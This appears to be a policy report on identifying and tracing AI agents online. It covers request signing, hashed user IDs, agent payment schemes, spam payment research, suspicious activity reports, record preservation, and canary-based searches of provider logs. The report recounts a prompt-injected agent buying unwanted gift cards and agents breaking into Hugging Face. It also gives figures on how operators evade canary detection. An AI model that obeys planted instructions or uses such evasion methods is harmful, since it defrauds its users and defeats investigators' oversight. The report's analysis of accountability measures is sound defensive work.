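### Blocking one user of a shared agent

When thousands of people use the same hosted agent, their requests reach a website from the same pool of IP addresses. Suppose one of Shopagent's 10,000 users tells the agent to buy every pair of a limited-edition boot from Bootshop for resale. If Bootshop blocks the address the orders come from, it also blocks other users whose agents share that address, and the reseller's next session may start from a different one.

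A signature made with one key for the whole service has the same weakness. Bootshop can be sure the requests come from Shopagent, but if it refuses them, it loses 9,999 other shoppers. Many agents visit websites through hosted browsers, which add another layer of sharing because a single browser platform may serve hundreds of companies, each with its own agent and users.

Amazon's AgentCore Browser is one such platform. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) reported that AgentCore was signing requests with one key for the whole service and planned to give each customer its own. Almost a year later, Rijo still described the separate keys as planned. Separate keys would let a website block one company's agent without blocking everyone on Amazon's platform. But AgentCore's customers are the businesses and developers who build agents, and Cloudflare states that the method doesn't identify individual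 users. If Shopagent were an AgentCore customer with its own key, its reseller would still share that key with the other 9,999 users.

More keys also make it harder for a website to know whose they are. Cloudflare's answer is a registry, a list of the locations where agents publish their keys. Anyone can publish a registry, and a website could subscribe to one for, say, academic research agents, just as some websites now import lists of unwanted crawlers. Each entry can lead to a card that gives the operator's name, a contact address, the agent's purpose and how many requests to expect from it. The operator writes the card and could give false details, so the card is only as reliable as the registry's checks.

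Websites can act against a single person by using Cloudflare's hashed user IDs, which are separate from the agent's signature. Cloudflare (2026) introduced them in March for some of its larger customers. When someone logs in to a website, Cloudflare converts the username into a code that stays the same on later visits. The website owner can see how active each code is and which countries its logins come from, and can block it. The same username produces a different code on another website, so two websites can't match their customers by comparing codes. Cloudflare says that this service doesn't log or store the username. It has to process the username to compute the code, though, so users still depend on Cloudflare to keep that promise.

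With a hashed user ID, Bootshop could block the reseller's account and continue to serve everyone else who uses Shopagent. This method relies on the customer's account with the shop, so it works whether or not the agent signs its requests, but it doesn't help with guest purchases or with agents that only read public pages. Bootshop could have suspended the account without the CDN's help, but the CDN can see the account's behaviour across many addresses and stop its requests before they reach the shop's server.

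| What the website blocks | Who loses access | How the reseller could return |
|---|---|---|
| An internet address | Everyone whose agent is using that address | Start a session from another address |
| The service's signing identity | All users of that agent service, or of the whole platform if its customers share a key | Switch to another service |
| One platform customer's key | All users of that customer's agent | Use an agent from another company |
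| A hashed user ID | One account at one website | Open a new account, or buy as a guest |
| One agent instance, if identifiers for instances existed | One session | Start a new session |

If each user had a separate signing key and their agent used it on every website, the websites could match the key and combine their records of that person. Flanagan worries about this kind of matching, even where nobody set out to identify the user. A code that differs from site to site, like Cloudflare's, avoids most of this problem but can't support a block that applies across sites.

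### Cloudflare's November 2026 proposals

Cloudflare returned to these problems in two posts in November. *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), published on the 4th, introduced tools that let website owners see which personal agents visit and manage those agents' access. *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published the next day, gave a longer argument for why such tools are necessary.

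That argument concerns agents that run on a company's servers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the post compares these agents to VPNs because they hide the user from the website. Websites have been able to refuse VPN traffic and ask people to switch the VPN off. Cloudflare argues that this will stop working when most visits come through agents, and that websites will then have to decide whether to trust an agent without knowing anything about the person using it. The post lists 14 resulting problems, including disputed purchases and articles that agents read without anyone seeing the advertisements, and argues that websites bear the cost of nearly all of them.

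Cloudflare proposes that users and websites keep the same relationship and responsibilities whether or not the user acts through an agent. A website should therefore be able to recognise a user who comes through an agent, serve them and hold them to account. The agent and the company that runs it should also be accountable, because an agent can do things no human visitor could, such as work around the clock on many tasks at once.

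The rule is reasonable, but it limits what websites can ask for as well as what agents can hide. Someone using an ordinary browser can look at every boot on Bootshop's website without giving a name. If the relationship is to stay the same, their agent should be able to do so too, and the shop should learn who they are only where it would have asked a direct visitor.

Cloudflare also offered its customers three kinds of control. They can see which agents visit, block some agents only on pages that carry advertisements, and use hashed user IDs to act against one abusive user of a shared agent. It announced a coalition on "trusted agent delegation" to take the matter to standards bodies, though Rijo notes that it did not name the members. Cloudflare has a commercial interest, since it sells bot controls to the websites whose costs it describes. It forecast that agents may overtake human browsing,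 but gave no date and no figure for current agent traffic. In September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) put automated traffic at more than half of what reaches the sites the company serves, but that total includes search crawlers and other programs as well as AI agents.

### Standards and adoption

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, when companies had already been using the protocol for more than a year. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, which is not yet a finished standard and whose details may change.

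The draft leaves out delegation, which South and colleagues address and Cloudflare's coalition wants to take up. A website that adopts Web Bot Auth today can therefore check which service is calling, but has no agreed way to check what the user allowed. According to Flanagan, two other IETF groups that deal with software identity and authorisation met jointly at the November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, and a separate session discussed how to trace delegation and interactions between agents.

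Several large companies sign at least some of their agents' requests. Lee's *The age of agents* announced Cloudflare's first group of "signed agents" in August 2025: ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that Visa and Mastercard built their schemes for agent purchases on the same signatures. Google began later. It calls its signing experimental, signs only some requests, and advises websites to keep checking addresses by default.

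Measurements of actual use are scarce. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) includes the most recent observation, from Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a company that helps websites detect bots. Segura reports that Meta began signing some requests from Muse around 12 October 2026, without an announcement. He gave no count or percentage, but said the number of signed requests was growing and still "relatively small". DataDome therefore continued to rely on fingerprinting, which is recognising software by technical quirks of its browser and connection. A website that treated every unsigned agent as suspicious in late 2026 would have turned away much of the legitimate agent traffic from two of the world's largest technology companies.

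### Agents that don't sign

The main objection is that harmful agents have no reason to sign their requests, and wider adoption wouldn't change that. A fraudster can leave out the three header lines and let the agent pass for an ordinary Chrome user, or sign every request properly and register a new domain when websites start to block the old one. Meunier and Major accept this, writing that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests" and does not try to stop anyone from changing identity.

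Signatures are most useful when an honest operator's agent causes harm. For example, the operator of the agent that bought gift cards only wanted boots. An agent stuck in a loop may also send a website a million requests without its operator noticing. Signatures also prevent a fraudster from posing as a well-known agent to get the access that websites give it. They do little against a malicious operator who knows that signing is optional.

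Websites could put pressure on such operators by using an allowlist, which admits the agents on it and refuses all others. A fraudster can get around a blocklist with a new identity for the price of a domain, but an allowlist keeps that identity out until the agent has earned a place, which it can then lose through misconduct. Cloudflare already has the means to do this. Its *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes a directory that tracks both good and badly behaved agents, and says the company will withdraw verified status from those that abuse its trust.

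But a public website can't refuse every unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign either. It can apply the allowlist only to visitors it has already recognised as automated. This would block unsigned programs that are easy to detect, but it could miss programs designed to look human, and an agent that works through its user's own browser may already look human. An allowlist therefore still depends on guessing which visitors are human, which signatures were supposed to make less necessary. CDNs continue to invest in ways to tell people from bots. Cloudflare's Precursor, for example, watches a visitor's behaviour over a whole session, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*.

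Stricter guessing about which visitors are agents can obstruct legitimate human visitors. Cloudflare (2026) notes that traffic can depart from the usual patterns of human browsing when a visually impaired person uses a screen reader or a company sends its employees' traffic through a security proxy. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of a shop's 100,000 daily human visitors, it would obstruct 1,000 people a day. They couldn't solve the problem by signing up for a registry, as an agent developer could.

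Harmless automated visitors would suffer too. Noble (2026), in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that journalists, researchers and watchdog organisations use automated tools to report the news and find security flaws. A journalist investigating a shop's prices may have good reason not to announce each visit to the shop. Small developers may be willing to sign and still not get onto the list. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare requires an application, compliance with its policy and a minimum volume of traffic, and removes agents that go quiet. A hobbyist's agent that checks three library catalogues once a week might never qualify. (How much power this gives to Cloudflare is a separate question.)

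The drawbacks of the list depend heavily on where a website applies it. A news site that refused unsigned automated readers on every page would shut out archivists and researchers to prevent fairly minor harms. A bank that offered agents a special channel for transfers would do little harm by requiring a signature there, since customers could still log in and make transfers themselves. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) advises public services and businesses to check signatures where agents provide them and also to limit consequential actions with spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. If Bootshop had asked the cardholder to confirm any order for more than two gift cards, it could have stopped the purchase of ten, whether the order came from an agent that signed its requests, an agent disguised as an ordinary browser or a person.

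## What do payment networks learn when agents spend money?

The bank that paid for the ten gift cards couldn't tell that an agent had ordered them, let alone that the cardholder had asked only for boots. Visa, Mastercard and Google have each published a scheme that would give payment companies some of this information.

### Three schemes for agent payments

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, mainly helps the shop. The agent signs its web requests much as it would under Web Bot Auth, and the shop or its CDN checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa says three kinds of information come with the signature: the agent's intention to look up or buy a particular product, data on whether the consumer has an account or has dealt with the shop before, and, optionally,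 payment details. If agents send the consumer data while they are still comparing prices, a shop could recognise people who would have browsed anonymously in person.

Mastercard Agent Pay gives the agent an "Agentic Token", a substitute card number that shows an agent is taking part in the payment and hides the real one. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the consumer's identity, their instructions and the outcome of the purchase, and that all parties can consult in a dispute.

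Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from September 2025, is an open protocol for proving what a user authorised. It works with different kinds of payment, and its published documents detail which company receives which record.

### One purchase under AP2

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records of an agent buying a pair of limited-edition sneakers for $199. The user approves the purchase in advance and is away when the agent makes it. Besides the agent and the shop, the purchase involves a credential provider (such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card), the shop's payment processor, and a "trusted surface". This is a screen that shows the user what they are about to approve, and it must run on ordinary code instead of a language model.

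1. The agent drafts two "open mandates", which set limits on what it may do. The checkout mandate names the shoe, the shop and a quantity of one. The payment mandate allows up to $200 for that shop.
2. The trusted surface shows the user both mandates, and the user approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. In the sample they expire after an hour.
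3. The agent fills a cart and the shop signs it, which commits the shop to the items and the price.
4. The agent signs two "closed mandates", one for this exact cart and one for a payment of $199. Both contain a digest of the signed cart, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandates against each other and issues a payment token. It may involve the card network at this point.
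6. The shop checks the cart against the user's limits and sends the token to its payment processor.
7. The processor confirms that the payment belongs to this cart and takes the money. The processor then signs a receipt for the payment, and the shop signs one for the order.

| Party | Records it can produce later | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Both sets of mandates and both receipts | The items, the shop, the amount, the card used and the user's limits |
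| Shop | Checkout mandates and receipt | The items, the price and the limits on what the agent could buy |
| Credential provider, card network and payment processor | Payment mandates and receipt | The shop, the amount, the card used and the spending limit, but not the items |

The payment companies receive only the digest of the cart. A bank might try to work out the items by computing the digest of every likely order and looking for a match. To prevent this, the AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires the shop to use a type of signature that differs each time, even for identical carts. The agent also has to hide any limits that a company doesn't need to check. For example, if the user approves five shops, the shop that makes the sale sees only its own name on the list.

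This separation works only to the extent that different companies fill the roles, and AP2 allows one company to fill several or all of them. A company that supplied the agent, the approval screen and the wallet would have the list of items, the payment details and probably the conversation that led to the purchase.

In the gift-card case, AP2 could have stopped the purchase before any money moved. Gift cards wouldn't have matched the checkout mandate, so the shop would have had to reject the order. But the agent drafts the mandates, so if it had read the planted instruction before asking for approval, it might have included the gift cards, and the user would have had to notice them on the approval screen. AP2 also allows mandates for repeated purchases within a budget, which are convenient but give a misled agent more room to buy things the user doesn't want.

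The records would also help with attribution, but only to a limited extent, because the user may not have signed them. Under one of AP2's models, the company that provides the agent signs the mandates in place of the user, and the key's label in the sample records suggests that they follow this model. Such a signature proves that the company vouched for the user's approval, so an investigator would still have to trust the company's approval process. The specification also leaves open how long anyone must keep the records and how an investigator would retrieve them. A bank that wanted to know what was in the cart would have to ask the shop or the agent's provider.

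All three schemes are still developing. AP2 has reached version 0.2, and working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, are taking over its standardisation. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) announced that Verifiable Intent's specification had been released as open source, but said that tools for using it with Agent Pay were still to come. Agent Pay became available to all US Mastercard cardholders in November 2025, according to *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*, a guide from Eco, a company that sells payment services. Even where Agent Pay is available, an agent can still type an ordinary card number into an ordinary checkout form, and the bank will then see what it saw in the gift-card case.

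### Stablecoins: public payments, unnamed payers

An agent can also pay without a card or a bank account by using x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025. It is named after the web's little-used error code 402, "Payment Required". When an agent requests a weather forecast, for example, the server replies with the code, a price and a payment address. The agent signs a transfer of stablecoins from its own wallet and repeats the request. The server delivers the forecast after it, or a company working for it, has checked the payment. The price can be a fraction of a cent, which would be impractical with a card.

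When an agent pays with a stablecoin, the protocol doesn't require a name or an account, so possibly nobody knows who the customer is. A wallet is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys, and an agent can create a thousand of them for free. But the transfer is recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger where anyone can see the two addresses, the amount and the time. A card payment, by contrast, is visible to only a few companies, including a bank that knows the customer. To identify a wallet's owner, investigators usually try to trace the money to or from an exchange that checks identities. If they succeed, they can follow the wallet's other payments without asking any company for records, and so can anyone else who learns whose wallet it is.

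Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can also block an address from sending their coins, a control that most cryptocurrencies lack. In August 2022, after the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from, Circle froze about $75,000 in the service's addresses. An issuer can do this within minutes and doesn't need the cooperation of the holder's bank, if the holder has one.

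However, the issuer first has to learn which address to freeze. An agent can empty a wallet in seconds, or swap its stablecoins for a cryptocurrency that has no issuer. The agent can also still use any other wallets it has. The recipient of an earlier payment keeps the money unless they choose to return it, whereas a cardholder can often dispute a charge weeks later.

Developers are starting to combine the two systems. AP2's documentation includes sample code for an agent that pays through x402 while the user is away. Electronic Payments International's *Visa introduces framework* reports that Visa has worked with Coinbase to make its protocol compatible with x402. A shop could then require a signed mandate with a stablecoin payment, but an operator who wanted to stay anonymous could buy from sellers that didn't require one.

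### Following the money behind spam

How well blocking payments stops an agent depends partly on whether the agent is spending money or collecting it. When an agent spends with a card, the cardholder's bank approves or declines each purchase within seconds, which makes this one of the fastest controls available, provided the bank recognises that something is wrong. An agent that collects money, for example by running fake shops, needs an account to receive it. The best evidence on cutting off such accounts comes from research on email spam.

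*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced spam advertisements from the email to the bank. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites, and identified 45 sales programmes behind the sites selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods or pirated software. They tried to place 120 orders, and payment was authorised for 76. They used a different prepaid Visa card for each order, and the card issuer gave them the transaction records. These records showed the acquiring bank, which collects card payments for the seller.

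The 76 orders led to only 13 acquiring banks, and three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. This estimate is weighted by spam volume, not sales. The researchers couldn't buy from every site, so they assumed that all sites in a programme used the same bank, which their repeated orders largely confirmed.

Banks were also the hardest part of the business to replace. A spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar and find a new server almost immediately, but opening a new account for card payments took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that US banks could refuse certain payments to the few acquiring banks that served spammers. They expected test purchases to reveal new accounts faster than sellers could open them.

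### What happened when accounts closed

Brand owners soon began complaining to the card networks about individual sellers, which let the researchers test the idea. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 programmes selling medicines or pirated software and completed 429 orders over about two years. Nearly every account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what the researchers found when they ordered again from a programme whose account had gone out of use.

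| Result of later orders | Accounts without a known complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Payment through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further successful order | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints mostly pushed sellers to other banks. The share with no further successful orders was only slightly higher after a complaint, and for medicines it was lower (13%, against 18% without a complaint). For software it was much higher (38% against 18%), but only 16 software accounts had complaints. One software company had pursued every programme it could find and complained again whenever a new account appeared. Sellers on Russian-language forums reported that the whole trade had closed.

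Moving to another bank was still expensive. Banks often withheld about 10% of a risky seller's revenue for months to cover refunds, and a seller who lost an account could lose that money too, sometimes more than a million dollars. One seller of medicines complained that Visa was doing them severe damage.

Some of the surviving sellers telephoned new customers or demanded a copy of their driving licence, to keep investigators from placing test orders. This also drove away real customers, and one seller said only about 10% of orders were going through. Others stopped selling the brands whose owners complained, or disguised their payments. In one case, payments for pirated software went through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. USENIX (2016) lists a talk by McCoy on "bullet-proof" card processors that specialised in keeping such sellers in business.

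Pill sellers also tried Bitcoin, without success, because few customers were willing to use an unfamiliar payment method. That obstacle may matter less for agents, since software can use x402 as easily as a card.

The spam studies support targeting payments when a harmful agent is part of a continuing business, but they give less reason to expect that this would stop the agent quickly. Thirty days was fast enough to hurt a business that ran for years, but an agent could defraud thousands of people in that time. The method also gives private companies considerable power. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security that it "doesn't require a judge". That makes it quick, but it also lets a company cut off a lawful customer, as critics of the payment blockade of WikiLeaks objected.

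### Harmful agents that don't need to pay

Many harmful agents never make or receive a payment that anyone could block. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on machines their developer already had and didn't need to buy anything. An agent that harasses someone can use free email and social media accounts. Others may run on hijacked computers, use stolen model access, or use an open-weight model on the operator's own hardware. An agent that steals documents may do all its damage before anyone demands a ransom, and criminals commonly demand ransoms in cryptocurrency, which leaves no acquiring bank to receive a complaint.

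In other cases there is a payment, but it doesn't reveal how the purchase will be used. An operator may pay for a server and a model subscription months before using them in an attack, and the bank will see two ordinary monthly charges. Payment controls are therefore most promising against fraud, unauthorised purchases and agents that must keep buying services to operate, and of little use against break-ins, harassment and sabotage.

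### Suspicious activity reports as a precedent

Payment companies could also report suspicious agents to the authorities instead of blocking them. Banks already do this with suspicious customers. In the United States, a bank must generally file a suspicious activity report when it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, according to the Government Accountability Office. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

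FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (about 13,000 a day), up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Banks and other businesses also filed 21.5 million reports on large cash transactions, which they must report even when nothing looks suspicious.

Investigators use this material heavily. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in the year, though more than 61 million came from agencies that have connected the data to their own systems. About 89% of the criminal cases opened by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, had at least one report about the main subject. At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to a suspicious activity or cash report ranged from 15% for international terrorism to 48% for a programme on organised drug crime.

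A link to a report doesn't show that the report helped, since someone who launders money is likely to attract reports anyway. Only about 12% of the tax authority's new investigations began with a report. The FBI counted about 20,000 suspicious activity reports on its subjects across five programmes, equal to roughly 0.4% of the year's total. Other agencies use the reports too, so the useful share is certainly higher, but nobody seems to know by how much. GAO found that agencies largely don't record how they use the reports or whether the reports affect their cases, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. Sources for a 2020 investigation by BuzzFeed News and its partners said that most of the reports are never read. The figure for cash reports is firmer. According to GAO, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4%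 of those filed from 2014 through 2023.

A suspicious activity report doesn't stop the payment it describes, and the bank may still process it. Banks file millions of these reports, which aren't designed to freeze or return stolen money. FinCEN has a separate Rapid Response Program for that, which takes urgent requests about known thefts. It handled 392 referrals in fiscal year 2025, in which victims had lost $362.6 million. FinCEN's partners froze half of that money and returned $95.5 million during the year. These may be cases where recovery looked possible, so the 50% may not apply to fraud in general.

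The harm to people whom banks report wrongly is much harder to measure. FinCEN's review gives figures for arrests, convictions and seizures, but none for mistaken reports or for customers who lost their accounts after one. US law forbids banks from telling customers about a report, so someone whose account is closed may never learn why and can't correct a mistake. If one report in 100 led a bank to close an innocent customer's account, up to 48,000 customers a year would lose their accounts, though the true number could be well above or below that.

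Banks also have good reason to report too much. They risk large fines if they miss something, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025 for breaches of the law that requires these reports. But the law protects banks from being sued over a report that turns out to be wrong. A similar duty for model providers, CDNs and payment companies would probably also lead them to report too much, with far more activity to report on. A higher threshold would help only somewhat. FinCEN found, in an analysis GAO cites, that doubling the $5,000 threshold would have cut banks' suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. Many harmful agents, including the one that bought the gift cards, may never spend enough in one transaction to reach any such threshold.

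US investigators can also ask banks about specific suspects instead of waiting for the banks to report them. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, an agency with credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts or transactions for a particular suspect. In fiscal year 2025, 1,065 such requests covered 6,883 suspects and produced 64,259 matches. The banks had to search their records to answer, but they didn't have to report on millions of other customers.

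## How would records be opened after an incident?

Suppose the cardholder in the gift-card case notices the charges after two weeks, while the model provider still has the prompts. Before anyone can use the prompts, someone has to stop the provider from deleting them, find the relevant session among many thousands, and decide who may read it.

Incident-triggered access keeps records closed until a defined incident occurs, and then opens only a defined part of them. No law seems to set out the whole procedure for AI agents, but police, prosecutors and providers could carry out most of it under rules written for email and cloud storage.

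| Step | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The victim or a company that reports the harm, then an authority that takes up the case | Server logs, messages, disputed payments |
| Preservation | Police, a prosecutor or a judge, depending on the country | Sometimes no more than the fact that an investigation exists |
| Search | The model provider, at an authority's request | A time, and something the agent read at that time |
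| Disclosure | Usually a judge for prompts and outputs; often a prosecutor for the account holder's name | Facts that connect the records to a suspected crime |
| Action | The provider, and later perhaps a court | The strength of the match and the harm that waiting would cause |
| Review | A court, a regulator or an auditor | A record of who asked for what, and what they received |

### What counts as an incident?

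The victim often starts the process, but the EU's AI Act also makes some AI companies report incidents themselves. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), its Article 73 has required providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that shops for boots would normally fall outside the rule. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice explains how.

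The Act's logging duties are not yet in force. They will require high-risk systems to log events throughout their lifetime, and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in one annex, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. For more than a year, a company may therefore have to report a serious incident before it is required to keep the logs that would explain it.

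Even then, the logs may not contain what an investigator needs. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify fields for an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory or tasks it hands to other agents. They add that six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually and nobody recognises the pattern until later.

Reporting an incident also doesn't give anyone access to the logs, so a system for opening them after an incident would need its own threshold. Requiring a threat to someone's life would exclude the ten gift cards, but accepting any disputed purchase would make providers open logs very often. It makes sense to set a different threshold for each step, because an order to keep a log for another month intrudes much less than an order to hand it over.

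### Keeping the records from deletion

Preservation means keeping existing records from deletion without yet disclosing them. In the United States, a government body can require this just by requesting it. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, the provider must then take "all necessary steps" to preserve the evidence it holds while investigators seek a court order or other legal authority.

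The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime that the United States has also joined, requires its members to be able to order the rapid preservation of computer data for their own investigations and for each other's. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation goes further by letting an authority in one EU country send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. It has applied in every EU country except Denmark since 18 August 2026, according to CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules*.

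| Tool | Who can use it | How long the provider must keep the records |
|---|---|---|
| US preservation request | Any government body | 90 days, plus 90 if it asks again |
| Budapest Convention | Authorities in member countries | Up to 90 days for a domestic order, which countries may make renewable; at least 60 days for another member's request |
| European Preservation Order | A judge, court or prosecutor, or another investigating authority with their approval | 60 days, plus 30 if necessary |

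The American version is the easiest to use and to abuse. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objects that it requires neither probable cause nor any factual basis. Tadayon writes in a law review article that Facebook, Google, Amazon and many others copy users' account information every day in response to such requests. Nobody in government has read the copy at that stage, but the user can no longer delete it, and it could leak. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues had a similar worry, that incident reports on agents can expose sensitive data and give attackers a new target.

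None of these tools can recover prompts that the provider has already deleted or never stored.

These rules also handle agent incidents poorly, because a preservation request normally names an account, and after an agent incident often nobody knows which account was involved. The alternative is to preserve everything from the minutes around the incident. Suppose 50,000 agents were using a provider during a ten-minute window. At 100 megabytes a day for each agent's outputs and new inputs, the estimate used earlier for storage costs, the provider would have to set aside about 35 gigabytes. The storage cost would be trivial, but the provider would be holding the private material of up to 50,000 customers to preserve the records of one.

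It isn't clear that existing law allows this. The US statute doesn't specify how precisely a request must describe the records. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225*, which reproduces the Regulation, a European order must name the user or an identifier such as an account name, unless its sole purpose is to identify the user. That exception might cover a request for records from a ten-minute window, but its drafters probably had in mind a single internet address rather than 50,000 conversations.

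### Searching for something the agent read

The method Chocron and colleagues propose for finding the account uses "canaries", distinctive signals that an agent reads and passes on to its model. Suppose an agent keeps sending abusive refund demands to a small hotel through the hotel's chat window. The hotel reports this to an authority, which could be the police, the chat platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company with an established relationship with model providers. The search then has four steps:

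1. The authority puts a canary into something the agent will read. For example, the hotel's next reply might mention an invented case number.
2. The authority records when the agent read the reply. It sends the canary to each participating model provider, with a narrow time window that allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in the window.
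4. The provider ranks any matches. It can then investigate and warn, slow down or suspend the account itself, or return the matches to the authority for further investigation or legal process.

The narrow window keeps the search manageable because the provider examines only the sessions active at that time. The method also doesn't require agents to identify themselves to every website they visit, or operators to register in advance.

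The first step is easy at the hotel because the agent is waiting for a reply. If an agent doesn't accept messages, the authority has to guess where it will go next. For example, an agent moving through a company's servers might open a planted file on the next one, and the file can then alert the authority. A wrong guess wastes time but doesn't implicate anyone, because a canary that no agent reads can't produce a match.

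An invented case number works well if the operator isn't trying to hide, because it is so unusual that a provider can search for the exact text and expect one result. Chocron and colleagues also count any passage in the agent's input as a canary if it is long enough and unique within the window. This suggests a way to investigate some past incidents in which nobody planted a canary. When the misled agent bought the gift cards, it probably read a confirmation page with an order number. The shop still has that number and the time of the purchase, and a provider that had kept its logs could search for both.

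A second kind of canary is designed for cases where a malicious operator prevents exact text from reaching the provider. It consists of several features of the content, such as the topic of a message, the writer's mood or a habit of speech. Each feature is common on its own, but the combination may be unusual. The authority chooses a few features at random from a long list, keeps the choice secret from the operator and works them into what the agent reads. The provider then uses a classifier to count the chosen features in each session, and a session with enough of them is a match.

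### How well the search worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. For conversations, they used a language model to generate 200,000 twelve-turn exchanges between a person and an agent, and added the chosen features to the person's messages. For web browsing, they put canaries into 10,000 real web pages of the kind an agent might collect to make scams more convincing. For hacking, they built an agent that tried to break into fifteen websites built for hacking practice, and put canaries in the websites' responses.

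Searching for exact text was almost completely reliable once the text reached the model. In the conversation and hacking tests, the search found every code the researchers had planted. Ordinary processing sometimes removed a code from a web page before the model saw it. The codes that lasted best were in visible text, and more than 60% of these survived even when another AI model extracted the page's content first.

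When a provider searches for a combination of features, it must choose how many of them a session has to show to count as a match. If it requires more, it accuses fewer innocent people but is more likely to miss the agent. The table gives two settings for each test, with the number of features required for a match and the number planted.

| Test | Unmarked items used to measure false matches | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
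|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 180,000 | 3 of 5 features: 96.4% found, 1.5% false matches | 6 of 9: 79.0% found, 0.20% false matches |
| Web pages | About 200,000 | 4 of 5: 96.9% found, 10.6% false matches | 6 of 7: 76.7% found, 0.23% false matches |
| Hacking sessions | 150 | 4 of 5: 96.4% found, 3.6% false matches | 7 of 7: 96.9% found, 1.8% false matches |

The paper also tests operators who try to evade the search. At the lenient settings, an operator who didn't know the list of possible features had little effect on detection, which was 96.2% for web pages and 92.9% for hacking, though it fell to 83.1% for conversations. An operator who knew the list but not the secret selection reduced detection further, to 93.9% for web pages, 71.4% for hacking and only 19.2% for conversations.

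Planting more features makes the search harder to evade. With nine features instead of five, the search still found 84.7% of conversations when an operator who knew the list tried to evade it. But that experiment used a threshold low enough to find every conversation when nobody was evading, which would probably also produce more false matches than the strict setting.

Evasion also made the agents worse at their work. In separate runs of the hacking test, the share of challenges the agent solved fell from 39% to 17% in one configuration and from 31% to 9% in another. That drop matters to someone running a skilled attack, but may not matter to a spammer who needs only one reply in a thousand.

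The conversation results are the best basis for estimating false matches, because the hacking figure rests on only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. But the conversations were synthetic, and the researchers did not test the method on a provider's live traffic. Real customers who write to a model all day may differ in ways that raise the false-match rate.

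### Why one match is not enough

Even a false-match rate of 0.20% can produce many false matches, because the provider has to search every session in the window. Suppose 50,000 sessions were active, only one belonged to the harmful agent, and the provider used the strict setting for conversations. The search would match 50,000 × 0.002 = 100 innocent sessions on average, and would have a 79% chance of matching the harmful agent's session. The chance that any particular match was the harmful agent's would be 0.79 ÷ 100.79, or less than 1%.

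The authority could plant a new random selection of features and search again. If the two searches are independent, the probability that an innocent session matches both times is 0.002 × 0.002, or 4 in a million.

| | One search | Two independent searches |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent sessions matched, on average | 100 | 0.2 |
| Chance of matching the harmful agent | 79% | 62% |
| Chance that a given match is right | 0.8% | 76% |

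The second search turns a nearly useless accusation into a fairly good lead, but it raises the chance of missing the agent from 21% to 38%. A third search would improve the lead further and miss the agent even more often. Each search works only if the agent is still reading what the authority plants, so this method can't identify an agent that has already finished its work.

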